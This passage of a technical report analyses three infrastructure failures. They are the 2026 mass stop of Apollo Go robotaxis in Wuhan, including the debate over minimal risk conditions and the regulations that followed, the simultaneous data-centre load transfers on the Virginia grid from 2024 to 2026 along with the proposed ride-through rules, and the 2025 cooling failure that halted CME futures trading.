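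If HK01's times are right, Lu's car stopped shortly after 8 pm, well before the first call that the police recorded. The car could still steer and drive when it moved to the shoulder, so permanent damage did not cause its long wait in the traffic lane. Its equipment may have worked all along, or the car may have needed a restored connection or a message from staff before it could move.

Another passenger reached an operator within seconds of pressing the SOS button, heard that there was a network fault, and got out. A third, Ms Zhou, told reporters that her car had warned of a problem from the start of the ride, driven on for more than ten minutes, and then stopped on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her leave.

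### Competing explanations

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that the simultaneous stops more likely resulted from a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers than from a fault in the driving software. This matches what customer service told passengers. Industry insiders quoted by the Shanghai outlet The Paper suggested that an unexpected condition had triggered a built-in safety check, which stopped the cars by design. Both explanations could be true, since a lost connection could have triggered the check. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported a similar view from analysts, who thought the designers of such a "safe stop" might not have considered what happens when many cars use it at the same time.

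The insiders also compared the event with Waymo's stops in San Francisco, where they said the cars had followed a stopping strategy that local rules require. The comparison is loose, because Waymo attributes its long stops to cars waiting for remote staff to answer.

A third explanation, which involves no lost input, is that Baidu engineers sent the cars a command to stop and collect data on the spot. Carscoops (2026), relaying a report by Nikkei Asia, attributed this account to an unnamed source. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that also draws on Nikkei Asia, called it a preliminary finding of the investigation and said that the engineers had acted without authorisation. It said that a final report was expected by the end of May.

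The passengers' accounts do not establish whether the cars stopped because they lost their connection or because they received a mistaken command. A warning more than ten minutes before a stop fits a lost connection with a grace period somewhat better than a sudden command, but staff could also have sent commands to different cars at different times. The two causes need different safeguards. A second mobile network might help against a lost connection, but it would not block a mistaken command. Protecting against such a command would require limits on who can stop the fleet, how many cars one command can reach, and whether a car may carry it out in a traffic lane.

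None of these explanations is official. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Apollo Go uses machine learning to perceive traffic, but nobody has shown that this part failed. Any of the reported triggers could have stopped the cars through conventional rules and commands.

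### The permit freeze and the return to service

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. On 14 April, China's industry ministry ordered local authorities to inspect their own road-test programmes and strengthen oversight, as Wang and Woo reported for Reuters. The order followed a joint meeting with the ministries for public security and transport.

The central government also stopped issuing permits for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed sources cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Services that already had permits could continue outside Wuhan, and Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were running normally. The freeze therefore limited how many cars a similar fault could stop,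 but it did not change how existing cars would respond to one.

Regulators had frozen permits once before, in late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that Apollo Go threatened taxi drivers' jobs. This time, they completed an industry-wide safety review in late June and began issuing permits again city by city, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to Momenta Global, for trials in Shenzhen.

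In early July, Wuhan residents began posting videos of Apollo Go cars on the streets, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could book rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal ifeng. FintecDaily described this as a partial return that avoided the busy city centre. Users in one of the districts could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

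Limiting the service to quieter roads reduces the harm if the cars stop again. But regulators have not published the findings of their review, so outsiders cannot tell whether Baidu has removed the cause or changed where its cars stop.

### Where a car is allowed to stop

SAE J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International, defines the widely used levels of driving automation. It requires a minimal risk condition to be a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody takes over. China's classification, GB/T 40429-2021, broadly follows the same levels, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

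J3016 does not require a "minimal risk condition" to be the lowest risk available, despite the word "minimal". Under its explanatory notes, a car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane, or return to a depot, depending on the failure and the conditions. J3016 is a classification system and sets no safety threshold for where a car stops, so a car standing in the middle lane of a ring road could meet the definition.

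Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, wants to change this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after the San Francisco blackout, he says he has pushed for four years to add to the definition a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. He argues that a car awaiting remote assistance deserves its level 4 classification if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better classification.

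He reasons that if a car creates a hazard by stopping and needs a person to resolve it, the human is still part of the fallback, and the level 4 label hides this from regulators and passengers. The Wuhan cars appear to fit this description even better than Waymo's, because some stood on fast roads until staff or police arrived.

Even level 3 may be too generous. J3016 allows the person who takes over at level 3 to be outside the car, but that person must be ready to drive it. Remote assistance staff who only respond to a car's requests for help do not qualify, and on the night of the outage some passengers could not reach an operator at all. Lowering the classification to level 3 would correct the claim that the cars can handle a failure without a human, but they would still lack the driver that level 3 requires.

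A minimum standard also has to allow for stops that no design can avoid, just as a human driver whose engine and steering fail will stop in the lane. The rule could require a car to leave the traffic lane whenever its remaining equipment lets it do so safely. Such a rule would need a test for "safely", and an investigator would need the car's records to check what was still working. But it would distinguish a car that cannot move from one that has only lost contact with its operator.

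In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) rethink minimal risk conditions based on how cars interact with people. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have also called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overloaded remote staff and blocked roads together.

### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

A car that loses its connection but is otherwise healthy has three main options. Each needs more working equipment than the one before.

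| Response | What must still work | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough power to control them | Rear-end collisions, trapped passengers and blocked emergency vehicles |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering, perception and onboard computing, plus a free place to stop | Hitting someone during the manoeuvre, or finding no safe place |
| Finish the trip | The same equipment for longer, plus a usable map and the ability to resolve every scene without help | Missing a road closure or a stop command, or getting stuck farther on |

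Stopping at once is easiest to justify when the car's software cannot identify what has failed. If two sensors give conflicting readings, steering across a lane means relying on data that may be wrong. Stopping in the lane also brings the car to rest sooner, and on a slow city street the drivers behind usually have time to react. A rule to stop immediately is also easier to test, because engineers do not have to foresee every place where the car might try to park.

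On a fast road, the danger is that vehicles behind will hit the stopped robotaxi. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop. If that driver is two seconds, or 44 metres, behind a van that swerves around the robotaxi at the last moment, the driver will hit the robotaxi at about 68 km/h unless there is room to swerve as well.

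The risk of stopping in the lane also grows with time, whereas pulling over involves a single manoeuvre. If *r* vehicles approach each minute, each has a probability *p* of hitting the stopped car, and the car stands there for *T* minutes, then

expected collisions = *prT*.

If all collisions are equally serious, pulling over is safer than stopping in traffic when its expected number of collisions is lower. Suppose 25 vehicles approach each minute and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the stopped car. The expected number of collisions is 0.0025 for a one-minute stop, so even a small risk in pulling over could outweigh it. For a 20-minute stop it is 0.05, so pulling over is safer unless the manoeuvre is very dangerous.

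A mass outage lengthens *T* because cars have to wait for crews. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to clear a car, a single stopped car is cleared in 20 minutes. With 100 stopped cars, the crews need ten rounds, so the last cars are cleared after 200 minutes and the average is 110 minutes. The expected number of collisions per car rises from 0.05 to 0.275. These assumed figures probably overstate the risk of long stops, because a traffic jam slows the vehicles behind. But they show why stopping in the lane can be a poor choice for a fleet even when it is defensible for one car.

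Zhu told Jiemian that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why pulling over cannot be a universal rule. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching more than 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

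The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash for a report that Cruise published in January 2024. It found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and its rules for that case called for the car to leave the traffic lane. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian's location. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. California had by then suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging.

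Pulling over was dangerous in the Cruise case because the car had just hit something and misidentified what it was. A lost data connection does not by itself make a car's perception of the road less reliable. A sensible fallback would keep the car in place after a collision until someone has checked around it, but move it out of the lane after a lost connection if the sensors and steering pass their checks. This depends on the car correctly diagnosing what happened, which Cruise's car failed to do.

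A car that finishes its trip after losing its connection doesn't add another stopped car to the road, and its passenger doesn't have to walk along an elevated highway. This is harder to justify on longer trips, because the car cannot receive an order to avoid a fire scene and its operator may not know that a passenger needs help. Driving to the next suitable exit is a compromise, especially where a ring road has no shoulder. The car must then store onboard everything it needs for that distance, including the map and the software to choose a stopping place, because it cannot request them from a server.

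### The rules on lost connections

UN Regulation No. 157, the first to cover automated driving, applies to level 3 systems on motorways and similar roads. If the driver does not respond within 10 seconds to a request to take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. Under the original version, in effect from 2021, the car slowed to a stop within its lane. An amendment adopted in 2022 also allowed lane changes. Because the regulation covers cars with a driver on board to take over, it is a poor guide for a robotaxi that cannot reach its remote staff.

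UN guidelines from 2024 also cover driverless cars. If no human is available to take over, a car that cannot continue should put itself into a minimal risk condition. The car therefore needs its own fallback, but people still dispute which stops qualify as a minimal risk condition.

At the time of the Wuhan outage, China had only a recommended national standard for automated driving systems, and local governments set most of the rules for robotaxis. The industry ministry had proposed stricter requirements in February 2026. The draft would require a level 3 car to carry out a "minimal risk strategy" if its driver did not respond, which could include moving out of the way of traffic, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

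A later draft, completed in June, addressed the problem that Zhu suspected in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the ifeng portal, says that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its onboard systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff. This rules out a design that needs a remote response to leave a traffic lane, but it is less clear whether stopping in the lane would count as reasonable.

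Regulators approved the mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It covers level 3 and level 4 vehicles, and TechNode reported that the final text includes remote assistance. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and specifies when and how the system must carry out a minimal risk strategy. Baidu's Apollo unit and other companies helped draft it. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, eleven months after Apollo Go's cars became available again in Wuhan.

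## Data centres that left the Virginia grid together, 2024 to 2026

When a data centre detects a disturbance on the grid, it switches to its own batteries and generators and keeps working, so the grid suddenly loses that demand. This is sensible for a single building, but many data centres in northern Virginia stand close together on the same transmission network, and they have repeatedly disconnected from it at the same time.

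Data centres in Dominion Energy's area transferred large loads off the Virginia grid on 10 July 2024, 17 February 2025 and 22 July 2026. Dominion is the utility that owns the lines. Each time, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., had to rebalance supply and demand.

Fixed settings in power supplies and control equipment triggered the transfers, not a decision by an AI system. AI computing matters here because it adds to the load. POWER Magazine reported that PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for roughly 30 GW of that growth.

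### How a building leaves the grid

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the servers and continuously measures the incoming voltage. When the voltage falls too far, the UPS stops drawing power from the grid and powers the servers from its battery. Schneider Electric, which makes UPSs, gave 3 milliseconds as a typical reaction time in its slides for NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid.

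The UPS has to protect itself as well as the servers. It needs more current to draw the same power at a lower voltage, about 59% more at 63% of normal voltage, which may exceed what its input circuits can carry. Schneider's older models therefore run normally between 85% and 115% of normal voltage. Between 50% and 85%, they may switch to battery, depending on their load, and below 50% they always do.

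Once the grid voltage has been stable for one second, these models move the load back to the grid gradually, over 10 seconds by default, and the grid operator sees a short dip in demand. If the grid does not recover, a diesel generator takes over before the battery runs out, and the operator sees a lasting loss of demand.

Some data centres also count voltage dips. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the typical limit as three dips within one minute. At the third dip, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand, even if the grid recovers immediately.

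Another design, the diesel rotary UPS, can keep a load off the grid for a long time after even a single brief dip, without needing a counter. It stores energy in a flywheel, which carries the load while a diesel engine starts. Staff then typically have to return the load to the grid manually.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so the breakers automatically reconnected the line to test it. The fault was still there, so they disconnected it again. Each attempt briefly lowered the voltage nearby.

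The line was set to make three attempts from each end. The first attempts coincided, so there were six dips in all, including the original fault. NERC published their times and durations:

| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

During the dips, voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The dips lasted about a third of a second in total, and the utility's protection cleared every fault correctly. Even so, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, although the utility had not disconnected any of it. About 1,260 MW of that dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours.

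This timing suggests that the counters were responsible. At Schneider's default settings, a UPS takes about 11 seconds to return its load to the grid, so one without a counter would have finished before the third dip. It would have switched to battery again at the third dip and been back on the grid within half a minute of the sixth. A site with a limit of three dips in a minute reached it less than 16 seconds after the fault.

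Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, traced the loss to about 60 points of connection at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW. The largest loss was under 6% of the total, so no single site could have caused the event, and keeping any one site connected would have made little difference.

The dips reached all the sites together, so they were a common cause. The backup supplies worked, so the data centres' own protection did not fail. But grid planners had prepared far less for a sudden loss of demand than for the equally sudden loss of a large power station.

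### Why losing demand raises frequency and voltage

The generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that sets its frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America. When demand suddenly falls, turbines keep delivering almost the same mechanical power for a moment while the generators deliver less electricity. The surplus speeds up the machines. Before automatic controls react, frequency rises at a rate of

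df/dt = f₀ΔP/(2E),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the surplus power and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. Suppose generators with a total capacity of 500,000 MW each store enough energy to run at full output for 4 seconds. E is then 2 million megawatt-seconds, and losing 1,500 MW of demand raises frequency by about 0.02 Hz per second. Losing 3,800 MW raises it by nearly 0.06 Hz per second. In practice, automatic governors soon reduce the turbines' power and slow the rise. In July 2024, frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle.

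Voltage rises when data centres disconnect because less current flows through lines and transformers, so less voltage is lost along the way. These components also consume reactive power, which sustains magnetic fields without doing useful work. This consumption grows with the square of the current, so halving the current reduces it to a quarter. Utilities install capacitor banks to supply reactive power when demand is heavy. When demand suddenly drops, the banks stay connected and push the voltage too high.

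Voltage peaked at 107% of normal in July 2024. Dominion's operators removed nine capacitor banks within seven minutes to bring it down, according to the utility's slides for NERC's conference. Neither voltage nor frequency reached a dangerous level. But high voltage can damage equipment. It can also prompt more data centres to switch to backup power, which raises voltage further and turns the common-cause event into a cascade.

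### The events of 2025

Much less information is available about the loss of load on 17 February 2025. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* puts it at about 1,500 MW, the same as the year before. It was one of several transfers of 500 to 1,700 MW that Dominion had recorded by February 2026, each after a line fault that the line's protection had handled correctly. The load took more than three hours to return after the first two transfers, but most of it returned within about 15 minutes after the later ones.

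Dominion had installed meters at 51 data centres to learn why they responded differently to voltage dips. Some stayed on the grid throughout, regardless of how far they were from the fault, and sites owned by the same company sometimes reacted differently to similar dips. This suggests that a site's equipment and settings matter more than its location.

### 22 July 2026

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free of its sleeve on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia. The apparent cause was overheating from incorrectly tightened bolts, according to Dominion's preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The breakers cleared the fault and tried to reconnect the line several times, as in 2024.

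Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33, 24 seconds after the line first opened. Voltage then rose, and a second group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of load, also moved to backup power. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

The published totals for the event differ because they measure different things:

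| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2,970 MW | Dominion's first recorded loss |
| 4,069 MW | The sum of Dominion's two recorded losses |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |

*Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives a figure of "roughly 3,000 MW", which matches the first loss alone. PJM's initial total of about 3,800 MW matches the fall in demand across its whole area. In November, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) raised the total to nearly 3,900 MW, which is close to the fall in Dominion's zone. This is probably the best estimate of the net loss, about 22% of the zone's demand. The two recorded losses may add up to more because some load had returned before the second, or because Dominion measured them over different intervals.

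The timing of the second loss is less clear. Dominion puts it at 7:57:40, but PJM's readings show almost the entire fall by 7:56:45. The breakers made their last two attempts at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30, so if Dominion's time is right, the resulting voltage dips could have helped trigger the second loss. If PJM's time is right, the dips came too late, which would support its account that the high voltage caused the second group to leave. Dominion planned to complete a formal analysis of the line failure in September 2026, but PJM's November account did not settle the timing.

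### The operators' case

Data-centre operators have good reason to protect their equipment first. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, wrote in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a personal commentary for POWER Magazine, that "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." The operator pays for a failed server, but a sudden transfer to battery mainly harms the grid and its generators.

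The dips were also too deep for servers to withstand without help. Bauer noted that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told NERC that its members design their sites around the ITIC curve, an industry guideline for what voltage computer equipment should tolerate and for how long. The curve allows for a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds, and a drop to 70% of normal for half a second. In July 2024, voltage fell far below 70% of normal for 40 to 60 milliseconds at a time, so it was reasonable for the data centres to switch to battery.

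Locking the load onto backup power is harder to justify, but it can keep a site from being caught with a depleted battery. Each dip uses some of the battery's charge, and several dips in a row may be the start of a longer outage, so the site moves to its generators early. The coalition also stressed that cooling is critical after a disturbance, because its motors can trip even while the UPS keeps the servers running.

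Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and "disconnecting too early", PJM Inside Lines reported. He and Savalia partly agree. Savalia wants operators to retire the counters and coordinate their settings with the utility's reclosing practice, and he wants utilities to publish that practice. An operator cannot set a counter sensibly without knowing how many times a nearby line will try to reconnect.

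Savalia also describes the drawbacks of staying connected during a disturbance. The disturbance reaches further into the building, and operators must install fault recorders, share their settings and test the site with its computers running. Some equipment needs new firmware, and some needs design changes that take years. He acknowledges that some existing equipment cannot stay connected at all.

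### What a ride-through rule requires

A ride-through rule sets out which disturbances a site must withstand without leaving the grid. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, covers data centres and similar sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. It sets these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
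|---|---|
| Above 120% | No minimum |
| Above 110% and up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site that stays connected may still reduce its consumption as much as it needs to while the voltage is below 50% of normal, so the UPS can still use its battery. But the site must return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Schneider's older UPS models take about 10 seconds to do this. The company has updated firmware that needs only 0.3 seconds after a short dip, so some sites may be able to comply without replacing their UPS.

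The draft also bans transfers based only on the number of dips. If a site's equipment makes a counter necessary, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. The events of 2024, with six dips in 82 seconds, would only just have fallen within this limit, and one more attempt by the line to reconnect could still have triggered a mass transfer. AEP, another utility in PJM's area, requires sites to withstand only two voltage disturbances in a row, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). A site with a three-dip counter could meet that requirement.

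The draft rule is weaker on high voltage. It allows sites to disconnect from the grid if voltage stays above 110% of normal for more than a second, when disconnecting would raise the voltage further. The rule would therefore prevent a second wave of disconnections like the one in July 2026 mainly by preventing the first wave.

Cooling equipment may also trip when voltage falls below 35% of normal, and voltage fell that low in parts of the area in 2024. A data centre could then comply while its servers run without active cooling until the equipment restarts.

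PJM filed its proposal with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 16 November 2026, asking for it to take effect on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load, so a rule that exempted existing sites would not cover the main source of the recent transfers. But Savalia warned that some changes take several years, which is longer than the deadline allows. PJM said in its September draft that it was exploring extensions.

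### Varied settings, slower reclosing and a staged return

Savalia blames the simultaneous transfers partly on companies that copied the same design from one campus to the next. Varying the settings would spread out the loss. If the 1,260 MW that left at the third dip in 2024 had been divided equally among counters set to trip at three, four, five and six dips within a minute, only 315 MW would have left at that point. Another 315 MW would have left at the fourth dip, about five seconds later. The other 630 MW would not have locked onto backup power, because no minute contained more than four dips. This reduction comes from the higher limits rather than the variety, since no counter would have tripped if all had been set to five dips.

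Differences between data centres also make the grid harder to predict, because planners need a model of each site. Dominion found that it could not determine how an individual data centre behaves without detailed measurements at its grid connection.

Utilities can also change how they reconnect a line, and NERC recommends that they consider the possible loss of load when they set up automatic reclosing. If Dominion had delayed the attempt that caused the third dip by another 45 seconds, and kept the spacing of later attempts, no three dips would have fallen within any one minute. The margin would have been less than half a second, and the change would not help with rotary systems or stricter counters. It would also keep a line out of service longer after a temporary fault, affecting every customer who depends on it.

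After a dip of a few milliseconds, the load should return at once, because the generators are still producing the power for it. After several minutes, operators have already turned generation down, so a sudden return would cause a shortage. If 3,800 MW came back evenly over 10 seconds, generators would have to add 380 MW every second. Over 30 minutes, they would have to add about 127 MW every minute.

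A staged return therefore needs a second rule for longer absences, and someone to decide which site reconnects first. Sites that wait burn more diesel and have less fuel left if another disturbance follows. In early 2027, PJM plans to develop limits on how fast large computing loads may change their consumption.

### NERC's alert and standards

When the Virginia transfers began, NERC's mandatory standards did not cover data centres. They applied mainly to companies that own or run the grid and its power stations. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, with responses due by 3 August. NERC called on grid planners to collect data from large computing sites, including how their UPS is configured, their trip settings and when they return to the grid, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. It also called on planners to study the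 stability of areas with such loads at least once a year, Utility Dive reported.

Such data would help planners anticipate a large transfer but would not prevent one. Savalia notes that when a site's settings are in doubt, the Texas grid operator advises planners to assume the worst case, in which the site leaves the grid when voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and does not return during the simulation. A site can avoid this assumption by documenting better performance, which may give data centre operators a reason to cooperate.

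On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest transfer, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They use the same 50 MW and 100 kV thresholds as PJM's proposal. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

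These first standards focus on conditions for connecting to the grid and data for modelling. They set no minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to cover in another standard in 2027. Bernabeu pointed out that wind and solar plants had caused a similar problem because their inverters disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed, and he expects the same for data centres.

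### Texas

Texas acted before PJM, and its ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026 on the grid ERCOT operates, which covers most of the state. ERCOT's proposal covered sites of at least 75 MW where electronic equipment, mainly for computing, accounts for at least half of demand. As in PJM's draft, a site must return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds after voltage recovers. Henry, an engineer at the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, reports that a NERC working group has recommended the Texas rules as a baseline for the rest of the continent.

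The rules are more lenient towards existing sites. They exempt data centres that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some that had already signed contracts. The requirement covering voltage dips to between 50% and 80% of normal is not fully enforceable until 2028. This spares operators expensive refits, but the exempt sites can still disconnect together, so the rules will limit the growth of the problem more than its present size. ERCOT had 5,728 MW of large loads in operation by February 2026.

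Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, also requires large loads that connect after that year to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when a shortage forces it to shed load. This equipment is useful when the grid has too little power, but it cannot keep a data centre connected during a voltage dip. It also creates a new risk that a mistaken or malicious command will disconnect many sites at once. Limiting how much load a single command can disconnect would reduce that risk, but it could slow the response to a real shortage.

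## The cooling failure that halted Chicago futures trading, November 2025

On the evening of 27 November 2025, CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, halted its futures and options markets because the data centre that runs them was overheating. The building is in Aurora, Illinois, about 50 miles from Chicago. CME sold it to CyrusOne, a data-centre company, in 2016 and now rents space there for its computers. CyrusOne said the site never lost power.

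Staff operated the cooling plant with little automation, and neither company attributed any part of the failure to machine learning.

### How the halls overheated

In a typical plant of this kind, chillers move heat from the water that cools the computer halls to a second water circuit. That circuit carries the heat to cooling towers, which release it outdoors. Water left in an idle tower can freeze and damage it, so staff drain some towers before cold weather.

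On 26 November, the day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors switched the Aurora towers to cold-weather mode without following protocol, according to a confidential report reviewed by Bloomberg and cited by Carrier Management (2025). CyrusOne publicly acknowledged that the workers had overloaded the cooling system by not following the standard procedure for draining the towers (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025).

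Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 am Chicago time on 27 November. CME announced the halt at 8:41 pm, more than 16 hours later. During the outage, the temperature inside the data center rose past 100°F (38°C) despite the frigid weather, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

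CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. De Wet (2025), in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, described the plant's cooling as N+2, meaning it had two more units than the load required. But incorrectly drained cooling towers can cause every chiller that depends on them to fail, including the spares. Each chiller that stops leaves more heat for the others, so a cascade may have followed, but the companies' statements are too brief to confirm it.

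On the day of the outage, the author Shanaka Anslem Perera argued more broadly that growing computing demand had exceeded the capacity to remove heat (quoted in Basar, 2025, *CME Outage is “True Black Swan”*). CyrusOne's later explanation does not support this. The plant failed after a procedural error, in cold weather, when it is easiest to release heat outdoors.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that CyrusOne added backup cooling within days. The company also revised its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training. The new procedures address the stated cause more directly than the extra equipment does, because the same mistake could also disable a larger cooling plant.

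### The markets that stopped

Trading had resumed by 7:35 am Chicago time on 28 November, almost 11 hours after CME's announcement. The Financial Express' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025), a Reuters report, puts the interruption at over 11 hours, while Bloomberg's reports put it at more than 10. CME's trading platform CME Direct stayed offline for most of that day.

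The halt affected futures on US Treasury bonds, crude oil, gold, and the Nasdaq 100 and Nikkei share indices, as well as major currency pairs on CME's EBS platform. It also stopped trading on exchanges that rely on CME's technology. Bursa Malaysia's derivatives did not trade again that day, although settlement continued. The Gulf Mercantile Exchange, in which CME has a stake, also halted trading, according to Rigzone's *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading*.

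Some trading firms keep their own servers in the Aurora building to receive prices sooner, and these servers also went offline. *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* reported that banks had to turn away clients who wanted to trade or clear contracts. The harm would probably have been greater on a normal day, because many American traders were away for the holiday. CME had averaged more than 26 million contracts a day in October.

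### How quickly a hall heats up

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. If cooling stops while the servers keep running, the temperature rises until something else absorbs the heat or the servers shut down. Backup power can make this worse if the UPS supplies the servers but not the chillers, because the servers keep producing heat without being cooled.

The air in a hall absorbs surprisingly little heat. If computers with power P run for a time t, and only the air takes up their heat, its temperature rises by

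ΔT = Pt/(ρVc),

where ρ is the density of air, V its volume and c the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. A hall with 3,000 cubic metres of air holds about 3,600 kg of it, and warming that by 1°C takes 3.6 megajoules (MJ). One megawatt of computing supplies 36 MJ in 36 seconds, enough to warm the air by 10°C.

This is an upper limit for the average air temperature. Real halls warm more slowly because server cases, racks, floors and walls also absorb heat, and the water already in the pipes is still cold. Individual racks can heat faster than the average if they draw in their own exhaust air.

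The table compares simple models of one megawatt of computing with no working chillers. The masses and volumes are illustrative, and the models assume that everything listed warms evenly. In reality, metal warms more slowly than the air, so the air in the second case would take between 36 seconds and 5 minutes to warm by 10°C.

| What absorbs the heat | Heat needed for 1°C | Time to warm by 10°C |
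|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cubic metres of air | 3.6 MJ | 36 seconds |
| The same air and 50 tonnes of servers and racks | 28.6 MJ | About 5 minutes |
| Eight liquid-cooled AI racks weighing 12 tonnes, with 2 cubic metres of circulating water | 14.4 MJ | About 2.5 minutes |
| A tank with 100 cubic metres of cold water | 418 MJ | About 70 minutes |

AI racks heat up faster because they concentrate the same power in much less metal. The third case also assumes that the pumps still work. In a liquid-cooled rack, water flows through metal plates attached to the chips. If the flow stops, heat builds up in the chips and plates. A chip that uses 1,000 watts would warm a one-kilogram copper plate by 10°C in about 4 seconds.

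A hall warms more slowly when only part of its cooling fails, because the remaining chillers still remove some of the heat. Suppose a site needs six chillers and has eight (N+2). If three fail, the other five can remove five-sixths of the heat, leaving one-sixth to warm the hall. The hall in the second row would then warm by 10°C in about 29 minutes instead of 5. CyrusOne's first warning came 16 hours before the halt, which suggests that the Aurora plant was still removing most of the heat for much of that day.

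### Safeguards against overheating

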